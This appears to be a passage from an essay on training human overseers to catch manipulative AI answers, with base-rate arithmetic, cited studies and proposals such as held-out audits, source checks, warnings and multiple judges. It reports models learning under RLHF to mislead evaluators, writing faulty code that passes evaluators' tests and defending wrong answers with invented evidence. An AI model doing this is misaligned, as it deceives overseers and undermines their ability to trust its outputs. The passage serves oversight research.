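An employer can train its existing staff cheaply and update the training when models start using new tricks. Overseers also often deal with unfamiliar subjects, where the briefing by Guo and colleagues seemed to help most. But those results came from fixed claims, whereas a model that learns from overseers' ratings changes in response to their training.

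Suppose a technique appears in 60% of manipulative answers and 20% of sound ones. Among the 1,000 answers, it appears in 30 of the 50 manipulative ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones. An answer that uses the technique therefore has a 14% chance of being manipulative, compared with 2.6% for an answer without it.

Now suppose that trained overseers mark down every answer that uses the technique. The model learns to avoid it, until it appears in only 10% of both manipulative and honest answers. The chance that an answer is manipulative is now 5% whether or not it uses the technique, so noticing the technique no longer helps. An overseer who treats its absence as reassuring will miss 45 of the 50 manipulative answers, up from 20. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the ratings reward whatever gets past the overseers.

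*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that training a model on stand-ins for human approval made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Evaluators usually checked computer programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing two such tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and contained fewer of the common errors people check for.

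A model can also learn which mistakes smarter overseers tend to miss. When answering questions about long texts, the models trained by Wen and colleagues defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and subtle errors about causes. But a model usually has to get more of the substance right to satisfy an overseer who checks it, whereas it can satisfy one who only looks for scapegoating by avoiding that technique. Cognitive ability should therefore hold up better than knowledge of a fixed list of techniques, though nobody has compared the two.

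AI judges can also get worse as training goes on. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a weakened AI judge stayed accurate for longer when the debate had more rounds. One of the debaters relied mainly on bluffing, which a judge can expose only by finding out whether the claim is true.

A company could reduce the problem by having some trained overseers audit a sample of answers and keeping their verdicts out of the training data. The model would then have no direct way to learn what those overseers look for. If they began to find manipulation that the ordinary raters had missed, the company would know that the ratings were no longer reliable. The audits would be less useful if both groups had taken the same course, because neither would catch a model that had learned to avoid the taught techniques.

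### Adding source checks and warnings

Checking sources should help trained and able overseers alike, but people can do it badly. After researching online, Recchia's freelancers became more confident in the AI answer even when the answer was wrong. This happened even in a group paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that confirmation bias led people to treat support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. A list of research questions written by the same AI model did not help either.

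An overseer should probably see the evidence and the opposing case before anyone, human or AI, offers a conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters had an AI assistant for checking facts in AI answers. They relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. In Recchia's first study, people who read arguments for both answers before talking to the model were more accurate when the model was wrong, although their overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

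Live warnings could help with attention, which neither a course nor a high test score guarantees. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a dismissible warning clearly reduced how often people followed a manipulative chatbot. But when manipulation is rare, an automatic detector has the same difficulty as a human overseer. A detector that caught 80% of manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones would interrupt the overseer 325 times in 1,000 answers, and 285 of those warnings would be false. The overseer might soon start ignoring them.

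The warnings might be more useful for choosing which answers to check. Suppose a source check rejects 80% of manipulative answers and clears 90% of sound ones. It would reject 32 manipulative answers and about 29 sound ones from the 325 flagged. More than half of the rejected answers would be manipulative, compared with 12% of those the detector flagged. The two steps together would still miss 18 of the 50 manipulative answers, and 325 checks of 20 minutes each would take about 108 hours.

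Another option is to use several judges. Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts after a debate, giving more weight to confident judges, and the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate added nothing. Judges' confidence can also help identify cases that need more work. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, Khan's judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. A company could accept such verdicts and send the rest to a specialist, if it first checked how reliable its own judges' confidence was.
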